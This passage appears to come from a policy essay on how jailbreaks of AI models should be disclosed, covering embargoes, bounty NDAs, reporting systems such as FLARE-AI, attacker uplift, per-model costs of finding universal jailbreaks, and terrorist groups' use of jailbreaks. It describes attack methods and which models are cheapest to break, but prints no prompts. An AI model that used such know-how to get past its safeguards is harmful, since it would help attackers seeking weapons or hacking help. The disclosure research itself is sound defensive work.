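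That auditor would need to be independent of MLCommons and its members, and free to publish an unfavourable conclusion. MLCommons could also keep a public list of who asked for access, who received it and why it refused the others, so that outsiders have some way to tell whether the restrictions are keeping out attackers or critics.

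## The case for telling developers before publishing

A researcher can keep a jailbreak from the public and still tell the organisation that can fix it. Advocates of coordinated disclosure want this secrecy to be temporary because its value changes over time. On the day the bakery researcher finds a prompt that extracts every recipe, hardly anyone else knows about it, and publishing it would let thieves use it before the bakery could respond. Some readers of published jailbreaks may be far more dangerous than recipe thieves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training its members to jailbreak models.

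Three months later the bakery has changed its chatbot, and the prompt mostly fails. Keeping the prompt secret now spares the bakery some embarrassment but does little for customers, who might like to know that the chatbot leaked and how long the repair took. On this view, delaying publication protects users while the company fixes the problem, but never publishing protects only the company.

That last claim is too strong for the exact prompt, which may still work on another company's model or after a small change. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and would let developers keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential even after a fix. Their position on publishing prompts is therefore closer to MLCommons's than to JailbreakBench's. They object mainly to keeping it secret that a safeguard failed.

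Setting a deadline for publication matters as much as delaying it, because a developer could otherwise postpone publication by never finishing the fix. Longpre and colleagues cite research that found disclosure greatly speeds up the release of patches for ordinary software. The same pressure might work less well for jailbreaks, because a developer in a hurry could block only the reported wording.

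### From report to publication

Jailbreaks have no settled procedure of their own, but software practice and the companies' policies suggest this sequence:

1. The researcher writes a report. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks for a summary, the severity, steps to reproduce the flaw, supporting evidence and any plans to publish. It has software flaws in mind, so a jailbreak report should add the model version, how the researcher reached the model, and how often the attack works.
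2. The developer acknowledges the report, which for software flaws Anthropic promises to do within three business days. The two sides then agree on an embargo date.
3. The developer reproduces the attack. If it works 30% of the time, five independent attempts will all fail about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so a developer who tries it only a few times may wrongly dismiss it.
4. The researcher or a coordinator tells the other affected developers. They need a common embargo date, since the first publication ends the secrecy for everyone.
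5. The developer deploys a fix, and the researcher tests it with the old prompts and some simple variations. Twenty failures in a row are encouraging, but the 95% Wilson interval for that result still reaches about 16%.
6. The embargo ends on the agreed date, or earlier if both sides are satisfied with the fix. A developer that needs longer should give a reason and propose a new date. If it has stopped answering, the old date stands.
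7. The researcher publishes, with or without the prompts, and the developer credits the researcher in its own account of the fix.

The third step is easier if both sides know in advance what counts as reproducible. OpenAI's (2026) public programme for reporting safety flaws accepts attacks in which hidden text hijacks a user's AI agent only if they work at least half the time. A similar threshold for jailbreaks would be simple to apply but too high for the most dangerous ones, because an attacker who wants weapons instructions would accept a prompt that works one time in ten.

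### What a disclosure statement should record

A paper that says only that its authors "followed responsible disclosure" gives readers no way to check any of these steps. Its disclosure statement should record:

- each organisation the researchers told, how they reached it, and any affected organisation they didn't tell, with the reason
- the dates on which they found the flaw, reported it, received an acknowledgement and published
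- whether they sent full prompts and code or only a description
- what each organisation answered, including an automated reply or none
- what the developer says it changed, and the success rate before and after, with the same prompts and number of attempts
- the length of the embargo and any extensions
- any payment, confidentiality agreement or right to review the paper before publication

A paper should record the developer's account separately from the researcher's measurements, because a model can also change for reasons unrelated to the report. It should also record reports that went unanswered. One unanswered report could easily be an accident, but ten papers describing the same company ignoring reports would be evidence of how that company handles them.

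### Reports that never arrive

Longpre and Appel argue in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer. Their piece summarises a 2025 proposal they wrote with 32 other people, including specialists in law and security. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre complains that reports tend either to get lost in a developer's inbox or to become a public shaming on social media, and that neither ensures a fix.

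The proposal includes a standard flaw report, which identifies the system, gives the time of testing, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it violates. For flaws in a model's answers, Longpre and Appel also recommend statistics on how often bad answers appear. A developer who knows that an attack works 30% of the time would know to keep trying after five failed attempts.

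Fear of punishment is another obstacle. Terms of service may prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection, and a broad reading could cover the thousands of test prompts in an ordinary jailbreak study. Longpre and Appel want developers to offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the company's published rules for testing. They also want protection against account bans, according to Stanford HAI. Most academics are probably more likely to face a ban than legal action, and a ban would stop them from testing the fix.

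Anthropic already has a safe harbour, but researchers who report jailbreaks can't be sure it covers them. Anthropic promises not to pursue people who follow its disclosure policy in good faith, but reserves the sole right to decide who has done so. The policy also excludes adversarial testing of models from its scope, yet invites people to email details of jailbreaks. Longpre and Appel's version is stronger because it would require evidence of a broken rule.

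Companies have reason to be careful about promising blanket protection to researchers, because criminals could use the promise as an excuse. During testing, a researcher who sends a thousand requests about nerve agents looks much like a criminal who does the same. Requiring researchers to register before testing would help a company tell them apart, but it would also exclude those who want to stay anonymous.

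### FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues then built a reporting system, FLARE-AI, after comparing 12 existing ones run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Nine of the 12 allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organisations, and only three allowed anonymous reports. OpenAI's form for security flaws was the shortest, with seven fields. The longest, with 53, was run by MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems.

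Publishing a jailbreak is harder than the nine-out-of-twelve figure suggests. Several of the twelve systems mainly handle ordinary security flaws, and Google's excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic and OpenAI also pay for biological jailbreaks through private programmes, which have much stricter terms and aren't among the twelve.

The survey found that only the forms from CERT/CC and Google included a question about whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to. This gap matters for embargoes, and organisations that receive reports said they need the information because it affects how urgently they must act.

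Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine from AI developers and 14 academics. Some security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. People who file reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted enough detail to act on. Developers, for instance, need to know whether someone used a model through its website, its API or another company's product, but most forms collected only the model's name.

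FLARE-AI is meant to satisfy both groups by showing only the questions that fit the case. The reporter first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether a malicious person could use it, and the answers determine which fields appear. Six fields are required, and the longest version of the form has 30. The reporter can download the finished report without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's servers, or choose organisations to send it to. The software suggests recipients based on the model named in the report and produces a file that the recipients' tracking systems can read.

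When FLARE-AI launched as a demonstration in July, it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). For the rest, it produced the report and a list of places to send it. That could still save a good deal of work, because Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate that telling a dozen organisations separately might take a day or more. They have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes, and companies can still choose not to respond.

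Sending one report to many places can expose a flaw before it is fixed. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, which is partly why FLARE-AI doesn't keep reports. But every recipient has a copy, and the suggested recipients include incident databases, some of which publish what they receive. A researcher with an unfixed jailbreak should leave those databases out until the embargo ends. It would also be sensible to send most recipients a description and give the full prompt only to those who need it to fix the flaw.

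### What the companies' terms allow

A *bug bounty* is a payment to outsiders who report flaws. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) noted that no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbots' answers. Anthropic was about to test one with HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a public contest the two companies also held, in February 2025, to find a universal jailbreak for a demonstration version of Claude.

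Rewards for reporting jailbreaks have since become fairly large. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Both programs require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal specified information.

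Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these agreements can silence researchers indefinitely, and the companies' terms support this claim. Anthropic lets participants say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not discuss any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without its consent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* applies its NDA to all prompts, completions, findings and communications. Neither company gives an end date for these restrictions. Anthropic may also use and publish whatever participants send it, indefinitely.

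Anthropic has a much more open programme for jailbreaks that get cybersecurity help from Claude Fable 5, which it set up after the US government reportedly suspended access to that model.

| Channel | Who can use it | Top reward | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | No jailbreak details without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, biology form | Anyone | None stated | No terms stated |
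| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber programme | Anyone | None | Findings, once the finder has coordinated timing with Anthropic |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Nothing that the NDA covers |

People who use the cyber programme are also allowed to report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is legally unclear whether the biology NDAs permit this. The most dangerous biological jailbreaks, which work on several companies' models, could therefore be the hardest to pass on.

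Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between Anthropic's two programmes better than the severity of the risks does. There may also be a more principled explanation. Anthropic defends public disclosure of software vulnerabilities by arguing that defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same report. A company can fix a vulnerability once it learns of it, but hospitals have no equivalent fix for a new pathogen. That is a good reason to keep biological answers secret permanently, but a weaker reason to stop a researcher from saying that a jailbreak existed and that Anthropic fixed it.

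Anthropic also allows itself a shorter wait when it reports flaws to others than it asks of people who report flaws to it. When it finds vulnerabilities in other organisations' software, it aims to publish the details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch. Software is usually easier to patch than a model, so jailbreaks may need longer embargoes, but that doesn't explain why the biology bounty's embargo has no end date.

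A researcher outside the bounty programmes can report a weapons-related jailbreak to Anthropic, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave go too far when they write that such a researcher has nowhere to disclose one safely to developers. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for universal biological jailbreaks, and the May 2026 version of its public bounty policy gives an email address for jailbreaks, although they are out of scope for rewards. Anthropic promises no timetable for jailbreaks through either route, so a finder can deliver the report but may have trouble with the steps that follow.

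They have a stronger case against some other companies. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is a single report, and the company may have acted on it without saying so. But SpaceXAI's bounty programme directs people who find problems with a model to the same email address, and someone who reports a jailbreak and hears nothing back can't tell whether publication would be safe.

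### Why companies resist

Google considers a reward programme the wrong tool for jailbreaks. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the company wants its programme to attract reports of security vulnerabilities and abuse, and asks people to report jailbreaks through its products instead. Such reports should include details of the model and the context, which Longpre and colleagues found missing from most forms.

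A good argument against paying for jailbreaks is that duplicates are hard to recognise. Suppose 500 people send a bakery's chatbot slightly different role-play prompts that all extract the lemon cake recipe. If they had found a fault in the bakery's website, it could trace every report to the same line of code and pay whoever came first. With a chatbot, it must decide whether it has received one jailbreak or 500, and it may have to refuse payment to people who can't check its reasoning. Google evidently considered this problem unsolved. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes plans for grants to selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to classify their impact and spot duplicates.

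A company can still accept reports without paying for them, as Anthropic does for Fable 5. Google could do so even if, as it claims, jailbreaks need long-term work, since reports would show which weaknesses outsiders can already exploit in the meantime. Google's current channels seem inadequate for this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found a "thumbs-down" button with no acknowledgement and a legal complaint form that doesn't guarantee any action. Neither had a place to describe a method that works across many requests.

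Confidentiality can do more than protect a developer's reputation. Anthropic gives accepted participants its set of harmful test questions and free access to a model with its latest classifiers. If the questions leaked, future tests would be less useful, and leaked details of the classifiers could help attackers get past them. Attackers may also get ideas from a jailbreak that has already been fixed. These are good reasons to withhold questions, prompts and technical details, but they don't justify withholding the fact that the safeguards failed.

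Developers may also worry about lawsuits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a developer's record of its models' risks could later help people prove negligence. If so, a developer might be legally safer never receiving a report. Better reporting forms or fairer embargoes wouldn't change that, but lawmakers could change it by making it riskier to ignore a report than to act on one.

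### A clearing house

The developers also judge the severity of jailbreaks in their own models. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to decide rewards for biology jailbreaks at its sole discretion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company that boasts about its safeguards has reason to play down a jailbreak that defeats them. Gleave says developers dispute how severe a jailbreak is and set their own timetables for fixes, even when the report comes from FAR.AI, which tests models for many of them.

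They want each company to publish a rubric detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and to allow appeals to an independent assessor. If the company overruled the assessor, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. Independent judging has been tried on a small scale. Longpre and colleagues describe an event at the hacker conference DEF CON where participants submitted reports of AI flaws with supporting statistics, and an independent panel settled disputes.

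As a longer-term measure, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a *clearing house*, an independent organisation that would receive jailbreaks from anyone who passed an identity check. It would grade each one by a common standard, tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish with credit, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and release figures on how often jailbreaks occur and how long fixes take.

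Longpre and Appel's proposal includes a similar Disclosure Coordination Center, which would set the date for disclosing sensitive flaws publicly and handle requests for more time. Longpre and Appel want companies' reporting systems to accept anonymous reports, whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave would check the identity of everyone who submits to the clearing house. Identity checks make it easier to pay people and enforce an embargo, but they would also deter anyone who fears a lawsuit, so they probably need a safe harbour as well.

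If developers fund the clearing house, a large contributor could compromise it by threatening to leave whenever it disliked a grade. A fixed levy would be safer than voluntary payments. The clearing house would also be the kind of central store that Longpre and colleagues warn about.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already brokered an agreement that lets members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks and how to fix them. In principle, a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one member could protect the customers of several. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave are still asking members to publish how much they use the agreement, so researchers can't assume that telling one company is enough.

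### Open-weight models

Coordination can still protect people when the affected model is open-weight, but an embargo that waits for every copy to be fixed would never end. The benefit of coordination depends on who controls the copy that an attacker uses.

Suppose the bakery built its chatbot on a free model it downloaded. A thief who wants the recipes has to go through the bakery's website, so the bakery can add a filter or switch to a newer model if somebody tells it about the jailbreak. A company that hosts the model for hundreds of such businesses can add one filter for all of them. Longpre and Appel's centre would therefore send reports to hosting services, sites that distribute models and app developers, as well as the original developer.

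It is hard to find every company that builds on a given model, since nobody has a full list of the products that contain it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC can now receive FLARE-AI reports, have experts review them, and arrange disclosure with affected developers and the companies that build on their models. It can also give a flaw a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability, and publish a note about it. A business that had never heard of the researcher could then find out that its chatbot was exposed. CERT/CC has to hold the note until the main hosting companies have had time to act, and the note can describe the flaw without including the prompt.

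Someone who wants help with a weapon can download the same model and run it privately, where neither the bakery nor a hosting company can apply a filter. An embargo does nothing about such copies. If the bakery were the only concern, a researcher might reasonably publish the prompt once the main hosts have installed their filters. If the same prompt also unlocks weapons instructions, publishing it will never become safe, and the researcher should publish only a general description.

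## Does withholding details hinder attackers?

That advice assumes that an attacker gets much less from a general description than from the prompt itself. If a reader could turn the description back into a working prompt in an afternoon, hiding the prompt would protect hardly anyone. What matters is uplift, which compares an attacker's chances in two situations:

uplift = chance of success with the released material − chance of success without it

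Suppose three thieves each have a week to get the lemon cake recipe out of the bakery's chatbot. An expert who has a 95% chance of succeeding unaided can gain at most 5 percentage points from anything the researcher publishes. A competent programmer might go from 20% to 70% after reading a description of the attack. Someone who has never programmed might gain nothing from the description but 80 points from a prompt to paste into the chat window. The uplift from publishing a jailbreak therefore depends on both what is published and who uses it.

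The artefacts also stay useful to attackers for different lengths of time. A prompt works until the bakery changes its chatbot. Attack code may outlast that change, since it can generate new prompts, and a description of the underlying weakness may outlast the code. Outputs stay useful almost indefinitely, because once the recipe is online, a thief doesn't need the chatbot and improving its safeguards won't help. It is therefore fairer to compare outputs with what a thief could find in a library or through a search engine than with other jailbreaks.

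### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 started a debate in which both sides drew heavily on software security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) doubted that the lessons from that field apply to AI, and proposed a general way to judge whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more.

How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from other attackers, and on whether they can understand and use it. (Anthropic's draft severity scale includes a similar factor, called discoverability.) The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. An original insight helps fairly expert people who couldn't quite have reached it themselves. Code helps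 less skilled people, since experts could rebuild it from the paper.

How much publishing details helps defenders depends on whether they already knew about the problem, how many more people will work on it, whether a good solution exists, and how hard that solution is to distribute. In 2003, a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use. The only complete remedy was to replace the systems, one building at a time, and locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility. A software company, by contrast, can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to everyone over the internet.

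Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication harms security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software. But they were thinking mostly of AI that imitates people, such as a cloned voice that criminals used to impersonate a chief executive, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Jailbreaks are closer to software flaws than much of the research they had in mind, because the company that built the model can use the jailbreak prompt to help retrain it.

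How close depends on who runs the model:

| Factor | Jailbreak on a hosted model | Jailbreak on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers manage without it? | Easily on some models, with great difficulty on others | Often, because people with the skill can remove the safeguards by retraining |
| Can attackers use it? | Anyone with an account can, until the company notices | Only people who can run the model, but nobody can cut them off |
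| Does a fix exist? | Usually for the reported attack, less often for the underlying weakness | For new versions and for copies that a company hosts |
| Can the fix reach everyone? | Yes, with one change | No, because old copies remain in use |

For a hosted model, a private report to the developer provides most of the defensive benefit, so publishing before the fix helps many attackers and few defenders. Publishing after the fix is much less risky and can still warn other developers. For an open-weight model, both effects are smaller. The only attackers who need the prompt are those who can run the model but can't retrain it or find a retrained copy, probably a fairly small group.

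Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude the popular argument that a release does little harm because similar material is already public or soon will be. JailbreakBench relies on a version of this argument. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ask what decision they want the whole field to make. That is the right question for a conference setting a policy, since the policy will apply to every paper. It is less useful to a researcher deciding whether to publish a single prompt that has already been on social media for months, because withholding another copy would achieve almost nothing.

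The framework also covers only security. A release that slightly favours attackers could still be worthwhile for the sake of the science.

### What happened after people published software flaws

Software security researchers have collected data on how vendors and attackers behave after a disclosure. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) studied vendors using records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. Disclosure raised the chance that a vendor would release a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times.

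In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied attackers using 14 *honeypots*, decoy computers on which attacks are easy to recognise because they have no legitimate users. During nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, they counted attempts to exploit 328 flaws chosen at random from a public database. At any given time, some of the flaws were secret, some were public but had no patch, and the rest had a patch. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks.

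The study compared changes in the number of attacks on public, unpatched flaws with changes for flaws that were still secret. On this measure, publication added an average of 0.74 attacks per computer per day. However, nearly all of that average comes from the first three of eight comparisons, each with a standard error of about 2, and the other five average roughly zero. A regression that allowed for lasting differences between flaws estimated an increase of only 0.11, no larger than the uncertainty in the estimates behind it. Publication probably did attract attacks, but the study doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how many.

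The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication if there was no patch, and 16 days after if a patch came out at the same time. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang infer that attackers learn from the patches themselves. An attacker can compare the old software with the new and see what the vendor changed.

Ransbotham and Mitra (2016) found in *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* that full disclosure leads to attacks but that the attacks end sooner. Counting attacks only in the first few weeks would therefore make full disclosure look worse than it is.

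The most relevant evidence on attack code comes from Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, which used data from nearly 500 organisations on flaws published between 2017 and 2020. When working code came out before the patch, attacks started an average of 98 days earlier. Organisations also took about ten days longer to fix the flaws, although supporters of early release argue that it speeds up fixes. According to SC Magazine, security companies took a median of 27 days to release signatures, the patterns that software uses to recognise an attack, when the code came first, compared with four days when the patch came first.

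Among flaws that attackers exploited, those with public exploit code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the others. This gap doesn't show that publishing code multiplies attacks by 15, because people probably prefer to write code for the flaws most worth attacking. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, on an earlier volume of the same research, suggests that public code may also inflate the count by making attacks easier to detect. According to Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start*, about two-thirds of the exploitation that organisations observed involved no known public code, and most flaws with public code showed no sign of exploitation.

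The finding about early code probably applies to jailbreaks on hosted models, because it depends only on attackers being able to use a release faster than the developer can respond. The finding that patches help attackers applies less well, because attackers can examine a software patch on their own computers but can only probe a new classifier that stays on the company's servers.

Jailbreaks are harder to fix completely than software flaws, though, and nobody seems to have measured whether public pressure speeds up the fixes as it does for software. Honeypots also record mass attacks rather than carefully targeted ones. When jailbreaks are used to get help with weapons, one successful user could matter more than thousands of failed attempts, so even a reliable count of attempts would be a poor measure of harm.

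### What it costs to find a jailbreak

Publishing a jailbreak would save attackers very little if they could find one themselves for the price of a meal. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding one for four leading models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, combined known techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,000 random jailbreaks and 500 more that experts helped design. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

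| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided ones | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the prices are out of date, but the reasoning still holds. A published prompt for Grok 4.5 would have saved an attacker roughly $58 in search costs, and one for Claude Fable 5 over $14,000. Withholding a prompt therefore hinders attackers most when the model has strong safeguards and can do something dangerous that less well-defended models can't. If a less well-defended model can do the same thing, an attacker who fails with Claude can try Grok.

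The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they exclude the work of building one. Releasing such a toolkit would save attackers that work. Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive methods, which adjust to a model's responses and are often more powerful but cost more to run.

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided jailbreaks were universal, compared with about 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and about 2%. Since both sets drew on the same techniques, the experts' advantage came from knowing which ones to use and how to combine them. A paper that ranks techniques by how well they work could therefore help an attacker even if it contains no prompts. This supports MLCommons's decision to withhold its attack settings and its detailed results for each model.

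Timm and colleagues adapted the public techniques instead of copying prompts because they expected developers to have patched any widely circulated wording. This assumption fits the sharp drop in one JailbreakBench attack's success rate on OpenAI's models. If it is right, a published prompt becomes much less useful on hosted models fairly quickly, but the technique behind it stays useful.

FAR.AI published the counts, the costs, a general account of the techniques, and two shortened transcripts with the jailbreaks removed. The affected companies received unredacted transcripts privately, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says FAR.AI deliberately withheld some attacks. But FAR.AI also named the weakest model and the field in which that model was cheapest to break (hacking, at $24). This probably helped attackers only slightly, since anyone with a similar toolkit could have tried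 all four models and soon found the weak ones.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The five-hour figure is for professional testers. A novice might need months or never succeed, so published details could save them much more than five hours.

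### From a description to a working attack

Fang and colleagues' system can rebuild many published attacks in about half an hour, some of them using only the text of the papers that describe them. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, such systems widen the Goldilocks zone to include people who can't program.

However, a research paper describes an attack in great detail. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to publish much less, perhaps only that a jailbreak of a certain general kind worked on a certain model until a certain date. The rebuilding results don't show whether anyone could recover an attack from that. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a universal jailbreak made from published techniques but leaves out the prompt. Its writer had to guess at the risk and worried that even this outline might let a malicious reader build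 something similar, but eventually decided to publish it.

### Documented misuse

The most detailed account of attackers using jailbreaks concerns Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the researcher Antonia Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members in Nigeria. They described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and other models to troubleshoot weapons, help design explosive devices and plan operations. They also reported getting past safeguards with jailbreaks, deceptive prompts and multiple accounts (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

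The group seems to have learned jailbreaking from other attackers. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that ISIS has offered training in it since 2023 and has taught Boko Haram commanders. DW reports that extremists also share prompts and links to conversations on Telegram. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks.

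None of these accounts traces a jailbreak to a research release. This is weak evidence that releases are harmless, because the accounts weren't written to establish where the techniques came from. A commander who learned a prompt from an ISIS instructor might not know whether the instructor had invented it, copied it from a forum or adapted it from a paper. Withholding papers wouldn't have stopped deceptive prompting or the use of extra user accounts, because neither requires research.

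Attackers' lack of skill also offers less protection when groups train their members. A group needs only one person who can read a paper and teach the rest. According to Small Wars Journal, Boko Haram's leaders restrict AI to trusted, trained operators, so the group's ability to use an attack depends on its best operator's skill rather than the average member's.

### The likely uplift from each artefact

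A short description that names only a general kind of attack probably helps attackers very little, since similar descriptions are easy to find. A full account of a new method can help them a lot, and withholding the code is becoming less effective as AI systems get better at rebuilding attacks from such accounts.

A working prompt gives the most immediate help to unskilled attackers. It helps them most before a well-defended hosted model is fixed, so a temporary embargo is worthwhile. After the fix, it helps much less, though some variations may still work. On open-weight models, the prompt keeps working, but many attackers have other ways around the safeguards.

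Attack code helps people who understand the idea but can't make it work, and it can generate new prompts to replace those that developers have blocked. The evidence from software suggests that releasing attack code before a fix is a bad idea, but it doesn't establish that the code should stay private forever, particularly for simple attacks that others can easily rebuild.

None of these studies measures how much harmful outputs help attackers, so the case for withholding the most dangerous outputs rests on strong reasoning, not measurement. Using a published output takes no skill at jailbreaking, and a developer can't fix an output that is already public. But withholding an output achieves little if the same information is in any textbook.

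### How to measure uplift directly

A randomised trial could replace much of this inference. A developer would train a model to refuse requests about a harmless subject, such as cake recipes, and protect the model with the same kinds of classifier used to block weapons requests. Researchers would then randomly divide volunteers into five groups, all with access to the internet and AI assistants. One group would get nothing else, and the other four would get, respectively, a short summary of a new jailbreak, the full paper, the paper with its code, and a working prompt.

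The main result would be the share of each group that extracted a set of recipes within a week. With about 80 people per group, the trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40%. The volunteers should range from novices to professional programmers, to show which skill levels each artefact helps most. Repeating the trial with new volunteers after the developer had fixed the jailbreak would show how quickly the uplift fades.

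Developers' logs might show how often real attackers read research, which studies of volunteers can't. A developer could count attempts that resemble a jailbreak before and after its publication, and compare the change with that for similar jailbreaks still under embargo. This would resemble the honeypot study, with embargoed jailbreaks in place of the secret flaws. Outside researchers would need access to the logs, since a developer might prefer a result that justified secrecy. Even complete logs would not include attacks by people running open-weight models in private.

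## Can findings be checked and models defended without full release?

Withholding prompts and code probably slows some attackers, at least for a while. It also hinders people who want to check a result or build a defence from it. How much it hinders them depends on what they are trying to do, and some checks require only the paper.

### What an outsider can check

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models, which are classifiers that screen requests before a chat model sees them. Young reports using 1,445 prompts, but the numbers given for the five sources add up to 1,545. Readers can find this discrepancy from the paper alone, but they would need the data to find out which number is right.

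| Claim | Paper alone | Gated artefacts | Open artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figures agree with each other | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every attack got the same number of attempts | Only if the paper gives the settings | Yes, from the log | Yes, from the log |
| The judge scored the responses correctly | No | Approved readers can relabel them | Anyone can relabel them |
| The attack works on an open-weight model | Sometimes, by rebuilding it | Yes | Yes |
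| The attack worked on a company's model that has since changed | No | Only from saved responses | Only from saved responses |
| The researchers reported every run | No | No | No |

Gated and open artefacts support the same checks but differ in who can do the checks and when. AdvBench is open, so Golchin and Wetter could count its near-duplicates without having to persuade anyone that the question was worth asking. They published their count in 2026, three years after the dataset's release.

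### Substitutes for open release

Maple and colleagues suggest several ways to check restricted work, including confidential appendices and verification by a third party.

A *confidential appendix* gives a paper's reviewers the prompts and responses, so they can check whether an attack matches its description and whether the "successful" answers are useless. But they see only what the researchers chose to include, and they seldom have time to rerun an experiment. Later readers don't see the appendix, so the review tells them only that the paper was accepted.

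An independent auditor with the full records can recalculate the success rates and check the judge's verdicts by relabeling a random sample of responses. If 5% of the verdicts are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Measuring the error rate precisely takes a much larger sample. The auditor must choose the sample, since the benchmark's maintainers could pick easy cases. Deleted runs are harder to detect, though the auditor could compare the log with the bill from the company that hosted the model.

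Auditors can disagree too. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) had five people separately judge whether a test of social bias used each of 196 precautions. All five agreed on 117 (Fleiss' kappa = 0.53), and most disagreements came from reviewers' mistakes or subjective questions. The reviewers were reading documentation rather than jailbreak records, but the result is a good reason to hire more than one auditor.

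In a *third-party reproduction*, another team runs the attack itself. This is the best way to catch invented results or a setting that the researchers forgot to mention. If the second team uses the same judge, though, it will probably repeat the judge's mistakes. And if the team had to rebuild the attack from a description, a low success rate might only mean that the copy was poor. Fang and colleagues' agents got noticeably lower success rates without the original code.

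An audit tests the labels, and a reproduction tests whether the attack works. Together they could check most claims in a jailbreak paper without anyone publishing a prompt, as long as the people who do the checking can publish what they find.

### How public tests wear out

Open release harms measurement as well as security, since developers can train models on public prompts and optimise them against public judges. McGregor and colleagues point out that a developer with a copy of a benchmark's judge could run it on every answer, block whatever it flagged, and get a perfect safety score.

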